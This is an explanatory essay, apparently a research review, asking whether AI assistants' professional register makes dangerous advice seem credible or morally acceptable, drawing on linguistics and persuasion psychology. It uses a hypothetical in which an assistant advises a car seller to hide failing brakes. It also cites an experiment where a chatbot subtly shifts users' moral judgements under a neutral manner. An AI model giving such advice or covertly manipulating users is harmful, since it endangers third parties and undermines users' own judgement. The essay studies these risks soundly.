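# Does a neutral professional register make dangerous guidance seem more legitimate?

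## What is a professional register, and what would it mean for it to lend legitimacy?

A register is a way of using language that suits a particular situation. Doctors write reports in one register and text their friends in another. The professional register is the neutral, impersonal, technical style that experts use at work. AI assistants such as ChatGPT often write in something close to it, and they may do so even when their advice could injure the user or somebody else. The concern is that a calm expert manner makes such advice look sounder than it is, or makes a harmful act look routine. Much of the evidence is indirect, because it comes from research on false advice or on how misdeeds are described.

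### How linguists define register

Discussions of register usually start with the work of the linguist Douglas Biber. *Register, Genre, and Style*, by Biber and Conrad, describes a register by the situation in which people use it, the words and structures common in it, and the function that connects the two. In conversation, two people talk directly to each other, often about their own lives, so they ask questions and say "I" and "you" often. A news reporter addresses nobody in particular and seldom has reason to mention her own feelings, so her report contains few questions and few uses of "I" or "you". Biber and Conrad point out that the situation comes first and leads people to use these features.

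Registers differ in how often they use particular features, and very few have a feature that no other register uses. Nouns and pronouns, for example, appear in both conversation and news reports. One passive verb therefore does not make a text professional. Biber and Conrad also distinguish register from genre, which concerns the conventional structure of a whole text (such as how a letter opens and closes), and from style, which reflects the taste of an author or a period. The features of a register serve a purpose in the situation where it is used. An engineer leaves herself out of a report because her readers care about the bridge. When an assistant writes the same way to a worried person at home, the features no longer serve that purpose, though the reader may still associate them with engineers.

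The features of a professional register that matter here are technical terms ("hypertension" for high blood pressure), nominalizations, passives without an agent ("it was decided", without saying who decided), an impersonal stance, an absence of emotion and an orderly layout. Nominalizations are nouns made from verbs, such as "disclosure" from "disclose", and they pack more information into each phrase. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of the opposite style. First-person pronouns, contractions and words such as "well" and "anyway" characterized the student reports, and earlier research had found these features more common in novice than in expert writing.

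### The failing brakes

Suppose a man selling his car asks an assistant whether to tell the buyer that the brakes are failing, and the assistant suggests saying nothing, which could get the buyer killed. The assistant could give this advice in any of four registers. Bold type marks the words that differ from the blunt version.

| Register | The suggestion |
|---|---|
| Blunt | Don't tell the buyer the brakes are failing. He can check the car himself. |
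| Professional | **Disclosure of** the failing brakes **to the purchaser is not recommended. Pre-purchase inspection of the vehicle remains possible.** |
| Warm | **I know selling a car is stressful, and I'm glad you asked.** Don't tell the buyer the brakes are failing. He can check the car himself. |
| Moralising | **Deceiving a person who trusts you is wrong, and you should be ashamed of it.** Don't tell the buyer the brakes are failing. He can check the car himself. |

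The professional version changes nearly every word and no longer mentions people. "Disclosure" leaves out who would tell, and "is not recommended" leaves out who is giving the advice. The warm and moralising versions each only add a sentence, but the moralising sentence judges the act, which adds content. It also seems inconsistent with the advice, since someone who talks like that would normally say "tell him". A comparison between a neutral and a moralising reply can therefore never be purely a comparison of tone.

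Even milder changes of voice tend to change the substance of an answer. A help page from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows answers to the same questions in seven styles. The "Efficient" answer to whether you could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket begins "Possible but limited", while the "Candid" answer begins "not really".

### What the professional register is not

People easily mistake a professional register for other qualities that often accompany it, most obviously correct content. The advice about the brakes is just as bad in a consultant's language as in a crook's. A text can also have its facts right and still sound wrong for its setting, as Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) note in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*

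Confidence is also separate from register. "Disclosure may not be advisable" sounds professional although it contains a hedge, a word that marks uncertainty, while "don't tell him" is certain but not professional. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which is about how assistants can weaken people's control over their own judgement, has one category for inappropriate confidence, such as a firm psychological diagnosis of somebody the assistant has never met, and another for directive advice, such as "you need to". A response in either category could be written in any register.

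A professional register can raise or lower processing fluency, psychologists' term for how easily a reader takes in a text. Dense noun phrases slow most readers down, while headings and numbered steps speed them up. The register also mostly lacks warmth, meaning friendly or empathic wording, but a lack of warmth isn't enough to make writing professional, since the blunt version lacks it too and doesn't sound professional.

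Euphemism, the use of a milder term in place of a direct one, is the hardest to separate from register because technical vocabulary supplies so many milder terms. The professional version in the table still says "failing brakes". If it had said "a braking-system maintenance item", the register would have been the same, but the wording would no longer have conveyed the danger. Technical language can also be the franker choice, as in the clinical phrase "high potential for overdose", which states the risk openly. An experiment that adds jargon and softens the facts at the same time cannot show which change affected readers.

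### Why assistants tend to sound this way

Assistants write much like professionals, with some exceptions. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) started from 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave about 500 words of each to six large language models (LLMs), the systems on which chatbots run, and told each model to write 500 more in the same style. They then compared the results with what the human author wrote next, for the 8,290 texts where every model gave a usable answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o used nominalizations at 2.1 times the human rate, but it used agentless passives, a textbook mark of professional prose, only about half as often as people did.

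Other comparisons found similar results on density. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, scored the output of 16 models on Biber's six dimensions, which are scales built from linguistic features that tend to occur together. Most models shifted texts away from involved, conversational language and towards informational language. Nieth and colleagues tested seven openly available models on five registers, and every model produced conversation less involved than real speech. The models came much nearer to human writing on how-to articles, the register closest to advice, though their articles tended to be less openly persuasive. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that ChatGPT's essays resembled Wikipedia entries in ways that human essays did not.

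A text can take no side on a question and still use emotional language. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of whom could use an LLM. Extensive LLM use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side, though participants chose how much to use it, which weakens any causal claim. But when three LLMs edited 86 student essays from 2021, they roughly doubled both positive and negative emotional language.

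The style most likely comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Reinhart and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 from before and after instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a model to answer questions and follow requests. The untuned versions used most stylistic features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions differed much more from human writing. Model size made little difference. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that tuning has this effect because developers train models towards answers that human raters score highly, and those raters, who come disproportionately from technical and educated groups, tend to reward orderly, clearly structured prose. This explanation is plausible, but developers do not publish the details of their tuning, and Reinhart and colleagues could not narrow down the cause further.

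Companies also choose a register for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, gives two replies to a user who takes fentanyl twice a week and asks whether that is bad. The approved reply describes the drug's potency and the risk of overdose and suggests talking to a healthcare provider. The rejected reply apologises and says that it cannot "in good conscience" endorse the habit. Both replies warn the user, but OpenAI rejects the second for moralising.

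OpenAI's help page calls the default style "clear and neutral", but its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the intended default as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in 2025, users complained that it sounded less friendly, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, and OpenAI promised to make it warmer. OpenAI has since added several styles, including "Professional", which the help page defines by formal tone, precise phrasing, clear structure and business jargon. But the page's sample of that style, on how to spend a rainy day, opens with "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here". Anyone testing the effect of register would therefore do better to examine the wording of the responses than to rely on the name of the setting.

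All these linguistic studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and counting nominalizations reveals nothing about whether a reader trusts them.

### What legitimacy would mean

The claim that a professional register lends legitimacy to dangerous guidance could mean three things. The register could make readers more likely to think the guidance is sound, which is epistemic legitimacy, or to think it is acceptable to follow, which is moral legitimacy. It could also make them more likely to follow the guidance, which is compliance rather than legitimacy.

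A person can believe that advice will work, approve of it, or follow it without doing the other two. The seller may accept that silence will get him a better price and still think it disgraceful. He may decide that silence is fair because buyers are responsible for their own inspections, then tell the truth because he likes the man. Or he may keep quiet because he needs the money, without believing that the advice is either clever or decent. Evidence that a calm voice makes people more likely to believe advice would therefore not settle whether the buyer is at risk.

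Researchers can measure the moral part separately. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), users rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9, then discussed it with a chatbot. Researchers instructed the chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and to shift the rating. It talked about pressure on the wrongdoer and reversible harm with users who had judged the event harshly, and about foreseeable damage and neglected alternatives with lenient users. Because the chatbot used different arguments to push people in different directions, its effect is not evidence about register, but the experiment does show that a chatbot can be polite and even-handed in manner while pursuing a definite aim.

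People often feel hesitation, discomfort or second thoughts before doing something that may be wrong. This moral friction can protect them and others by giving them time to reconsider. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) argues that a deliberate obstacle can interrupt automatic behaviour and make an emotional decision calmer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes one such obstacle, a yellow flag that appears when an AI system's prediction is uncertain. The person still sees the prediction and makes the decision, but has a reason to stop and think.

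Hesitation also carries information. According to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people who cannot settle a moral dilemma may be recognising a real conflict of values, while LLMs typically commit to one option. If the seller asked a friend about the brakes, the friend might wince before answering and so show unease, which the sentence "Disclosure is not recommended" does not convey. Whether wording alone can remove friction is an empirical question. It is related to what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, the ways in which people switch off self-blame. Friction is not good in itself, because a person who hesitates over sound medical advice may come to harm as a result.

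Much of the evidence depends on the difference between discernment and acceptance bias. Discernment is the ability to accept sound advice and reject unsound advice. Acceptance bias is a general readiness to accept advice, good or bad. Imagine that the seller receives ten suggestions about his car, five sound and five unsound. When they are worded bluntly, he accepts four of the sound ones and two of the unsound ones. Suppose that when the same suggestions are worded professionally, he accepts five sound and three unsound. He has become more accepting of both kinds but is no worse at telling them apart. If he instead accepts four of each, he can no longer tell them apart.

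In both cases he accepts more bad advice than before. If a study had given him only the five unsound suggestions, its results would not show whether the professional wording had made him worse at telling good advice from bad or just more willing to accept any advice.

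## Does advice seem more credible when it sounds expert or reads easily?

A professional register could make advice more believable by suggesting its writer is an expert. It could also change how easily the text reads, and people tend to believe what reads easily. Psychologists studied both possibilities long before chatbots existed, but they mostly used news articles, court testimony and trivia rather than dangerous guidance.

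### The name on the article

Research on expertise starts from source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students a booklet of four articles on controversial questions of the time, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. The same text about the submarine could carry the name of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for some students and *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, for others. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the class had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had said so of *Pravda*.

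The main results come from the 61 students who gave their opinions before reading, straight afterwards and four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss counted how often students moved towards an article's position and subtracted the cases where they moved away. Straight after reading, this net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. The gap varied by topic. It was 36 percentage points for the submarine, but on the future of cinemas a distrusted gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*. Students learned about as many facts from either kind of source, so the source's name mainly affected whether they accepted the material.

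Four weeks later the trusted sources' advantage had disappeared, with net change at about 12% for them and 14% for the distrusted sources. Hovland and Weiss thought that students had at first resisted anything from a distrusted source, then gradually stopped connecting the content with the name. Psychologists call such a delayed gain a sleeper effect, and they argued for decades about whether it is real. *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (Gillig and Greenwald, 1974) reports seven replications with 656 people that failed to find one, although the trusted source's advantage did shrink when people were unprepared to argue back. The encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects* cites a later synthesis that found the effect under certain conditions, such as when people thought hard about the message as they received it.

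The fading offers little reassurance about advice, because someone who asks an assistant about chest pain will act on the answer long before four weeks have passed.

Hovland and Weiss also had no neutral source for comparison, as they acknowledged. Their students may have believed Oppenheimer more than they would have believed an unsigned article, or they may have refused to believe *Pravda*. Similarly, when readers trust a professional reply more than a hesitant or sloppy one, the professional wording may have gained trust or only avoided losing it.

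The general finding has held up, at a modest size. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, pooled 53 sets of data covering 4,502 people. Credible sources beat non-credible ones by 0.35 standard deviations immediately and by 0.21 about two weeks later. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers vary, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.)

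### Caring about the answer without being able to judge it

Expertise doesn't sway everyone equally. According to the elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people who are both motivated and able to evaluate the arguments think them through, which the model calls the central route. Others take the peripheral route, relying on cues such as the speaker's expertise to reach a view without much thought.

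Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the part about motivation on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. Every student heard the same speaker argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Half learned that the university might introduce the exam the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it might do so in ten years. The arguments were either strong and backed by data or weak, for example that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The students also believed the proposal came either from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school.

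The table gives the students' average attitude to the exam on a standardised scale, where higher is more favourable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| When the exam might start | Commission, strong arguments | Commission, weak arguments | School class, strong arguments | School class, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

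When the exam might affect them, students were persuaded by the arguments, and the source made no significant difference. When the exam was ten years off, they were persuaded mainly by the source, and the commission was almost as persuasive with weak arguments as with strong ones. Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern when the sources differed in likability rather than expertise. Involved readers changed their minds more when they got more arguments, while uninvolved readers changed theirs more when they liked the communicator.

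A person who asks about her own medicine has a strong motive to weigh the reasons in the reply, but she may not be able to judge them. The Missouri students could judge the arguments, since anybody can see that a friend's good job proves little about exams. The woman may read every word of a reply about how two drugs interact and still have no way to tell a sound explanation from an invented one. In that case, the model predicts that she will fall back on cues such as an expert manner.

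The pooled data fit that prediction. Kumkale and colleagues found that credibility had the largest effect, 0.75 standard deviations, on people who had no existing attitude to the topic and knew little about it. The effect was 0.46 for people who had no attitude but knew a lot, and between 0.24 and 0.33 for people who already had an attitude. However, most of these studies used topics of little personal importance, so they don't show how credibility affects people who care about the topic.

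In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Cooper, Bennett and Sukel showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which scientists disagreed about whether industrial chemicals had made a man ill. Jurors found one scientist more persuasive with impressive credentials when his testimony was complex, but his credentials made little difference when he testified in plain terms.

Technical wording might therefore make bad advice seem more credible in two ways, by stopping readers from checking the argument and by suggesting that the writer is an expert. The second effect is still a guess. The jurors were told the scientist's credentials, and the Yale students saw a name. A chatbot's user sees only the product's name and the prose, and prose may not have the same effect as a credential.

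If an expert manner can make advice seem more credible, it should affect some kinds of advice more than others. A man selling a car with failing brakes already has opinions about honesty, so an expert voice should have little influence on whether he thinks it is decent not to mention the brakes. It may have more influence on a woman asking about her medicines, because she probably has no opinion on how they interact. On this evidence, an expert manner is more likely to affect whether guidance seems sound than whether it seems morally acceptable.

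### How witnesses speak

Court testimony provides better evidence about wording, because researchers can keep the facts the same and change how the witness talks. Conley, O'Barr and Lind taped more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham, North Carolina, for *The Power of Language* (1978). Some witnesses often hedged and hesitated, said "sir" and "please", let their statements rise like questions and overused words such as "definitely". The researchers called this style "powerless", since poor and uneducated witnesses used it most. Expert witnesses and well-educated professional men mostly avoided these habits, and the researchers called their style "powerful". A witness asked how long she had waited for an ambulance would say "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" in the powerless style and "Twenty minutes" in the powerful one.

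Actors then recorded one witness's testimony in both styles, and 96 undergraduates each listened to one version and rated the witness from −5 to +5. Another experiment compared ordinary formal testimony with speech the researchers called "hypercorrect," in which a witness strains to sound more formal than usual. They had noticed it in an assistant ambulance attendant who said "seventy-two hours" instead of "three days" and called a woman "comatose" when she had only been unconscious.

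| Rating of the witness | Powerful (female witness) | Powerless (female witness) | Formal (male witness) | Hypercorrect (male witness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.19 | 2.05 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.19 | −0.09 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 0.43 | −1.29 |

The gaps between the powerful and powerless versions were much the same whether the man or the woman delivered them. Listeners also found both witnesses more truthful and trustworthy when they used the powerful style.

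The first two columns are limited evidence about professional register, because powerful speech is short, direct and free of technical terms, so it resembles the blunt reply about the brakes as much as the professional one. It also lacks "uh", "you know" and "I guess", but assistants seldom hesitate in print. The woman's powerless recording contained 73 hesitations and 22 hedges, against 13 and 2 in the powerful one, so the ratings can't show which of these habits made her less credible. Hedges also change what a speaker claims. A witness who replies "Yes, I guess I do" when a lawyer asks whether she knows her way around town has claimed less than one who replies "Yes", and a listener may have good reason to trust her less.

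The hypercorrect witness is closer to the professional register, and listeners rated him poorly. Conley and colleagues concluded that listeners expect a person of a given background to talk a certain way and rate him lower when he tries to sound more formal than that. Readers may have no such expectation of an assistant, or may expect it to sound like a textbook, in which case stiff language would not hurt its credibility. The witness also misused some long words, which assistants rarely do.

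Warning people about style made little difference. Conley and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three versions of the jurors' instructions. One was the standard instruction, the second added that people have different ways of speaking, and the third also gave examples of powerless speech and cautioned that it might simply be how a witness usually talks. The gaps in the ratings did not shrink significantly. Even after the most specific warning, listeners rated the powerful male witness 1.94 for competence and the powerless one −0.86. A warning under a chatbot's reply not to be swayed by its tone might do no better, though courtroom experiments can't settle that.

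People can think well of a speaker without accepting what he says. For years, researchers found that powerful speech improved people's impressions of a speaker, but they could not show that it changed their minds about the topic. But *Language power and persuasion* (2005) found that powerful language made people more favourable to an imaginary electronics product, whether they read the message or watched it on video. People who read or heard powerless language had more thoughts about the speaker, which suggests that hesitant wording draws attention to whoever is talking. A smooth, impersonal reply may instead give readers little reason to wonder who is advising them.

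Powerful speech also doesn't help everyone. *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* found that the effect of hedges on a speaker's perceived authority depended on the speaker's expertise. In *She was quite capable of asserting herself*, Hildebrand-Edgar and Ehrlich examined a Canadian sexual assault trial in which the complainant spoke assertively. They argued that the link between assertive speech and credibility is not stable and varies among members of a community.

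### The price of confidence

Powerless speech probably hurts a witness partly because it makes her sound unsure. People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had people compare two imaginary financial advisers who estimated the chances that various shares would rise. Most people preferred the one who gave more extreme estimates, although he was overconfident and the other was not.

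Confidence can hurt a speaker's credibility when a listener catches a mistake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had mock jurors read testimony from witnesses who were more or less sure of what they said. An error damaged a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about the point she got wrong. After an error, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a more confident one. The jurors apparently cared whether a witness knew the limits of her knowledge.

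This correction works only if someone discovers the mistake. In *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people could see their record. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser seemed, the less interested people were in paying to see his record.

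Dangerous advice often resembles the second situation, because a person who takes two medicines together on an assistant's word may learn that it was wrong only when she falls ill. A confident reply gives her less reason to check beforehand. But a professional reply can also hedge, as real experts often do, and it should then gain credibility from sounding expert and lose some from sounding unsure. Anyone comparing registers therefore has to keep certainty the same or measure it separately.

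### Brain talk

Technical content can impress people even when it explains nothing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a proper explanation or a circular one that restated the finding. Some versions also included a sentence about the brain, which Neuroskeptic describes in *Critiquing a Classic* as impressive-sounding but completely irrelevant. People without training and students on an introductory neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying with the added sentence, but experts did not.

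The irrelevant sentence about the brain improved ratings of the bad explanations most. Non-experts could generally tell good explanations from bad ones, but the added sentence narrowed the difference in their ratings. This loss of discernment is among the closest parallels in this literature to the worry about dangerous guidance. However, the sentence also added new content. Someone who reads that a brain region is involved may reasonably suppose that scientists have measured something, whereas changing "don't tell the buyer" to "disclosure is not recommended" adds no apparent evidence.

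Replications have mostly supported the original result. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* lists one exact replication and two studies using mock news articles, all of which confirmed it. Across sixty experiments, however, the effect is mild on average and varies a good deal. It is larger when people rate how satisfying an explanation is or how well they understand it than when they rate how convincing it is or reach a verdict in a mock trial. Readers can apparently find an explanation more satisfying without being much more willing to act on it.

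The evidence is weaker for other kinds of scientific decoration. Michael et al. (2013) found that pictures of brains had almost no effect on how persuasive articles were, after combining their own replications with an early experiment that had suggested an effect, almost 2,000 people in all. A related claim is that people prefer explanations with irrelevant detail from any more basic science, such as biology in a psychological explanation or chemistry in a biological one. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a database of replications, records one failed attempt to replicate this. The replication may have been insensitive, because it also failed to show that people preferred good explanations to bad ones, which had been a particularly strong effect in the original.

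### When reading feels easy

Processing fluency, or ease of reading, affects belief differently. Readers notice that a statement is easy to read, usually without noticing why, and treat that ease as evidence that the statement is true. This is reasonable because familiar statements are easy to process, and statements people have seen many times are, on the whole, more likely to be true than ones they have never seen. The habit misleads readers only when the ease comes from something unrelated to truth.

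Repetition is the best-established reason a statement feels easy to read. People rate a statement as truer if they have seen it even once before. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that this happened even with claims people knew enough to reject, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. Legible print can have a similar effect. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the legible statements true slightly more often.

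Ease of processing may also affect moral judgement. In *Easy on the Mind, Easy on the Wrongness* (Laham, Alter and Goodwin, 2009), people judged a moral violation less wrong when its description was "discrepantly fluent", meaning easier to process than they expected. Taken at face value, a smoothly written suggestion to hide the brake fault could seem less disgraceful than a clumsy one with the same content. This is the most direct support that fluency research offers for a loss of moral friction. But participants in these experiments were judging other people's acts, not deciding whether to follow advice.

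### Long words are hard work

If people are more likely to believe text that is easy to read, professional prose should often be at a disadvantage. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer tested the effect of needlessly long words in a 2006 paper, *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. When he replaced many of the words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms, readers were less willing to admit the applicants. When he replaced long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones, readers thought its author was more intelligent. Readers also thought better of the writer of a passage by Descartes when they read the simpler of two translations.

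Another of his experiments shows a limit of the effect. Some readers got a text that was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner. They didn't hold the difficulty against the author and, if anything, overcorrected in the author's favour. Readers who expect medicine or law to be difficult may make a similar allowance for an assistant's dense paragraph, because they attribute the difficulty to the subject rather than the writing.

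Specialist terms can make readers warier, even when the writer needs them. In *Jargon as a Barrier to Effective Science Communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), 650 people read short texts about new technologies, with or without jargon. People found the jargon harder to process, and this difficulty was associated with more resistance to the message, a greater sense of risk and less support for the technology.

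The two mechanisms therefore lead to opposite predictions about the failing brakes. "Disclosure of the failing brakes to the purchaser is not recommended" sounds more expert than "Don't tell the buyer the brakes are failing", so it should be more credible if readers take wording as a sign of expertise. It is also longer and harder to follow, so it should be less credible and seem more wrong if readers judge advice by how easily it reads. No one can work out from general principles which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between a mechanic and someone who knows little about cars.

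Assistants rarely write like the graduate applicants in Oppenheimer's experiment. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o uses nominalizations heavily, but assistants also tend to break their answers into headings and short numbered steps. A reply with a few technical terms and a very clear layout could both sound expert and read easily. That combination would worry a safety researcher more than jargon alone, and the classic experiments did not test it.

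Several well-known fluency findings have failed to replicate, including one that matters here. A small experiment in 2007 suggested that people solve trick arithmetic problems better when the print is hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty makes them think. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. Heavy professional prose may likewise slow readers down without making them more careful, so it would be unwise to count on it to protect them.

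Another finding was that people judge food additives more harmful when their names are hard to pronounce. If this held generally, technical names for dangerous substances would act as a warning. Bahník and Vranka (2017), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, could not reliably reproduce the effect with new sets of made-up names. It reappeared when the difficult names were also longer, so length may have been responsible. The evidence that repetition affects belief is much stronger than the evidence for either of these findings, but repetition has little to do with register.

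### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

The experiments described so far concern human speakers or unsigned text. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) examined the credibility of AI sources with 1,502 American adults. Participants read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice, and were told that the answers came from a registered nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. One low-risk conversation was about eating eggs when trying to lower cholesterol, and another was about chest discomfort. Some participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room at once. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

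Participants rated how credible the advice was, from 1 to 5, and whether the patient should take it, from 1 to 4. The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small and 0.06 is medium.

| What varied | Credibility of the advice | Whether the patient should take it |
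|---|---|---|
| Source (nurse, AI nurse or ChatGPT) | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Expected or surprising advice | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Low or high risk | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Extra effect of surprise at high risk | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The human nurse's advice averaged 3.53 for credibility, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's and 3.13 for the AI nurse's. The two AI scores did not differ significantly, so presenting an AI as a trained health specialist did not measurably help its credibility overall. This is weak evidence against the idea that any sign of expertise makes advice more credible. However, the experiment did not vary the style of the answers, and a fluent medical answer might seem to demonstrate the competence that a label only claims.

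The content of the advice mattered more than the label in participants' decisions about whether to take it. Participants rated surprising advice as less credible than expected advice, by 0.20 points in the conversation about eggs and 0.48 points in the one about chest discomfort. They seem to have been more suspicious of surprising advice when the stakes were higher. But the surprising advice about chest discomfort was also less cautious, so participants may have objected to a patient staying at home rather than to the surprise. Either way, they resisted advice that conflicted with what they already believed about danger, which would not protect them from bad advice that sounds like common sense.

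The effect of source labels was probably at its strongest in this experiment, because Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who could not identify the source. None of the advice was clearly wrong, and participants judged what a stranger should do, without being in pain or afraid themselves.

In an exploratory analysis, participants who were more sceptical of doctors and medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a weak correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13). They did not rate ChatGPT more highly. Landrum and colleagues suggest that the AI nurse appealed to these people because it offered medical knowledge without belonging to the medical establishment. If so, a clinical manner could make an assistant's advice more credible to some of the people least inclined to check it with a doctor.

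## Does sanitised wording make a harmful act seem less wrong?

An expert manner probably does more to make advice seem sound than to make it seem morally acceptable. Moral judgement may depend more on the words used for the act itself. When psychologists described the same misdeed in harsh and mild terms, people judged it more leniently when the wording was mild, though they usually still thought it wrong. A professional register may not have the same effect, because technical wording isn't always mild.

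### How people switch off self-blame

Most of this research draws on Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. People normally avoid acts that break their own standards because they expect to condemn themselves afterwards. Bandura described eight ways of escaping that self-condemnation, and *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions* (Concha-Salgado, Ramírez and colleagues, 2022) sorts them into four groups. The table shows what the man selling a car with failing brakes might tell himself in each case.

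| What he reinterprets | Mechanism | What he might tell himself |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification | "My children need the money." |
| The act | Euphemistic labelling | "I'm selling it as seen." |
| The act | Advantageous comparison | "Dealers do far worse." |
| His responsibility | Displacement of responsibility | "The assistant told me to." |
| His responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | "Everyone with an old car does this." |
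| The consequences | Distortion of consequences | "He'll notice before anything happens." |
| The victim | Dehumanisation | "Buyers are vultures." |
| The victim | Attribution of blame | "If he doesn't check, it's his own fault." |

Sanitised wording is mainly a form of euphemistic labelling, which uses clean or convoluted language to make destructive behaviour seem benign. Impersonal grammar could also support other mechanisms of moral disengagement. A sentence such as "Disclosure is not recommended", for instance, may make responsibility easier to overlook. But advice can encourage moral disengagement in any register. The blunt reply "He can check the car himself" shifts blame to the buyer.

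Most of the evidence for the theory comes from questionnaires. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "It is alright to fight to protect your friends", and researchers compare their scores with their behaviour. Concha-Salgado and colleagues cite a review of 41 papers in which moral disengagement and aggression had a correlation of 0.35, a medium-sized association. This correlation doesn't show that moral disengagement came before the aggression. Researchers also tend to combine all eight mechanisms into one score, which makes it hard to judge the role of euphemism by itself.

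### Orwell, Cohn and Katz

Critics worried about sanitised language long before psychologists ran experiments on it. In his 1946 essay *Politics and the English Language*, George Orwell complained that governments bombed defenceless villages and called it "pacification". He thought people used such phrases to name things without calling up mental pictures of them. He also objected to Latinate words, many of which would suit a consultant's report, and said they fall on the facts like soft snow, blurring their outlines.

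The political scientist Carol Cohn spent a year among American nuclear strategists and described it in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). They spoke of "clean bombs" and called dead civilians "collateral damage". Cohn learned to talk as they did, and the better she became at it, the harder she found it to express her own values. When she used ordinary English, the strategists treated her as ignorant.

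In *The Ethic of Expediency* (1992), the rhetoric scholar Steven Katz analysed a 1942 memo in which a Nazi official asked for technical changes to vans that the SS used to murder people. The memo is orderly and businesslike, and it refers to the people inside the vans as the "load". Katz argued that the memo is a good document by the usual standards of technical writing, and that this should trouble anyone who teaches those standards.

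Such close readings examine real institutions and real harm, which no laboratory can reproduce. They can show what a text leaves out and how a group of specialists talks, but not whether the wording changed what anybody did, because there is no version of the memo in plain German to compare it with. Its author was already taking part in mass murder when he wrote it, so the language may have been a result of his indifference rather than a cause. Critics also choose their texts knowing what harm followed, and engineers write harmless memos in the same style every day. Cohn provides the closest thing to evidence of an effect, since she watched her own thinking change, but she was one person and she learned a whole way of reasoning along with the vocabulary.

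### Slaughterhouses and soft commissions

In *Controlling the narrative* (2021), Walker, Turpin and colleagues showed 1,906 Americans short statements about someone's actions, using either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. For example, one person might read that Emily worked at "a meat processing plant" and another that she worked at "a slaughterhouse". People judged the actions more favourably when they read the agreeable term.

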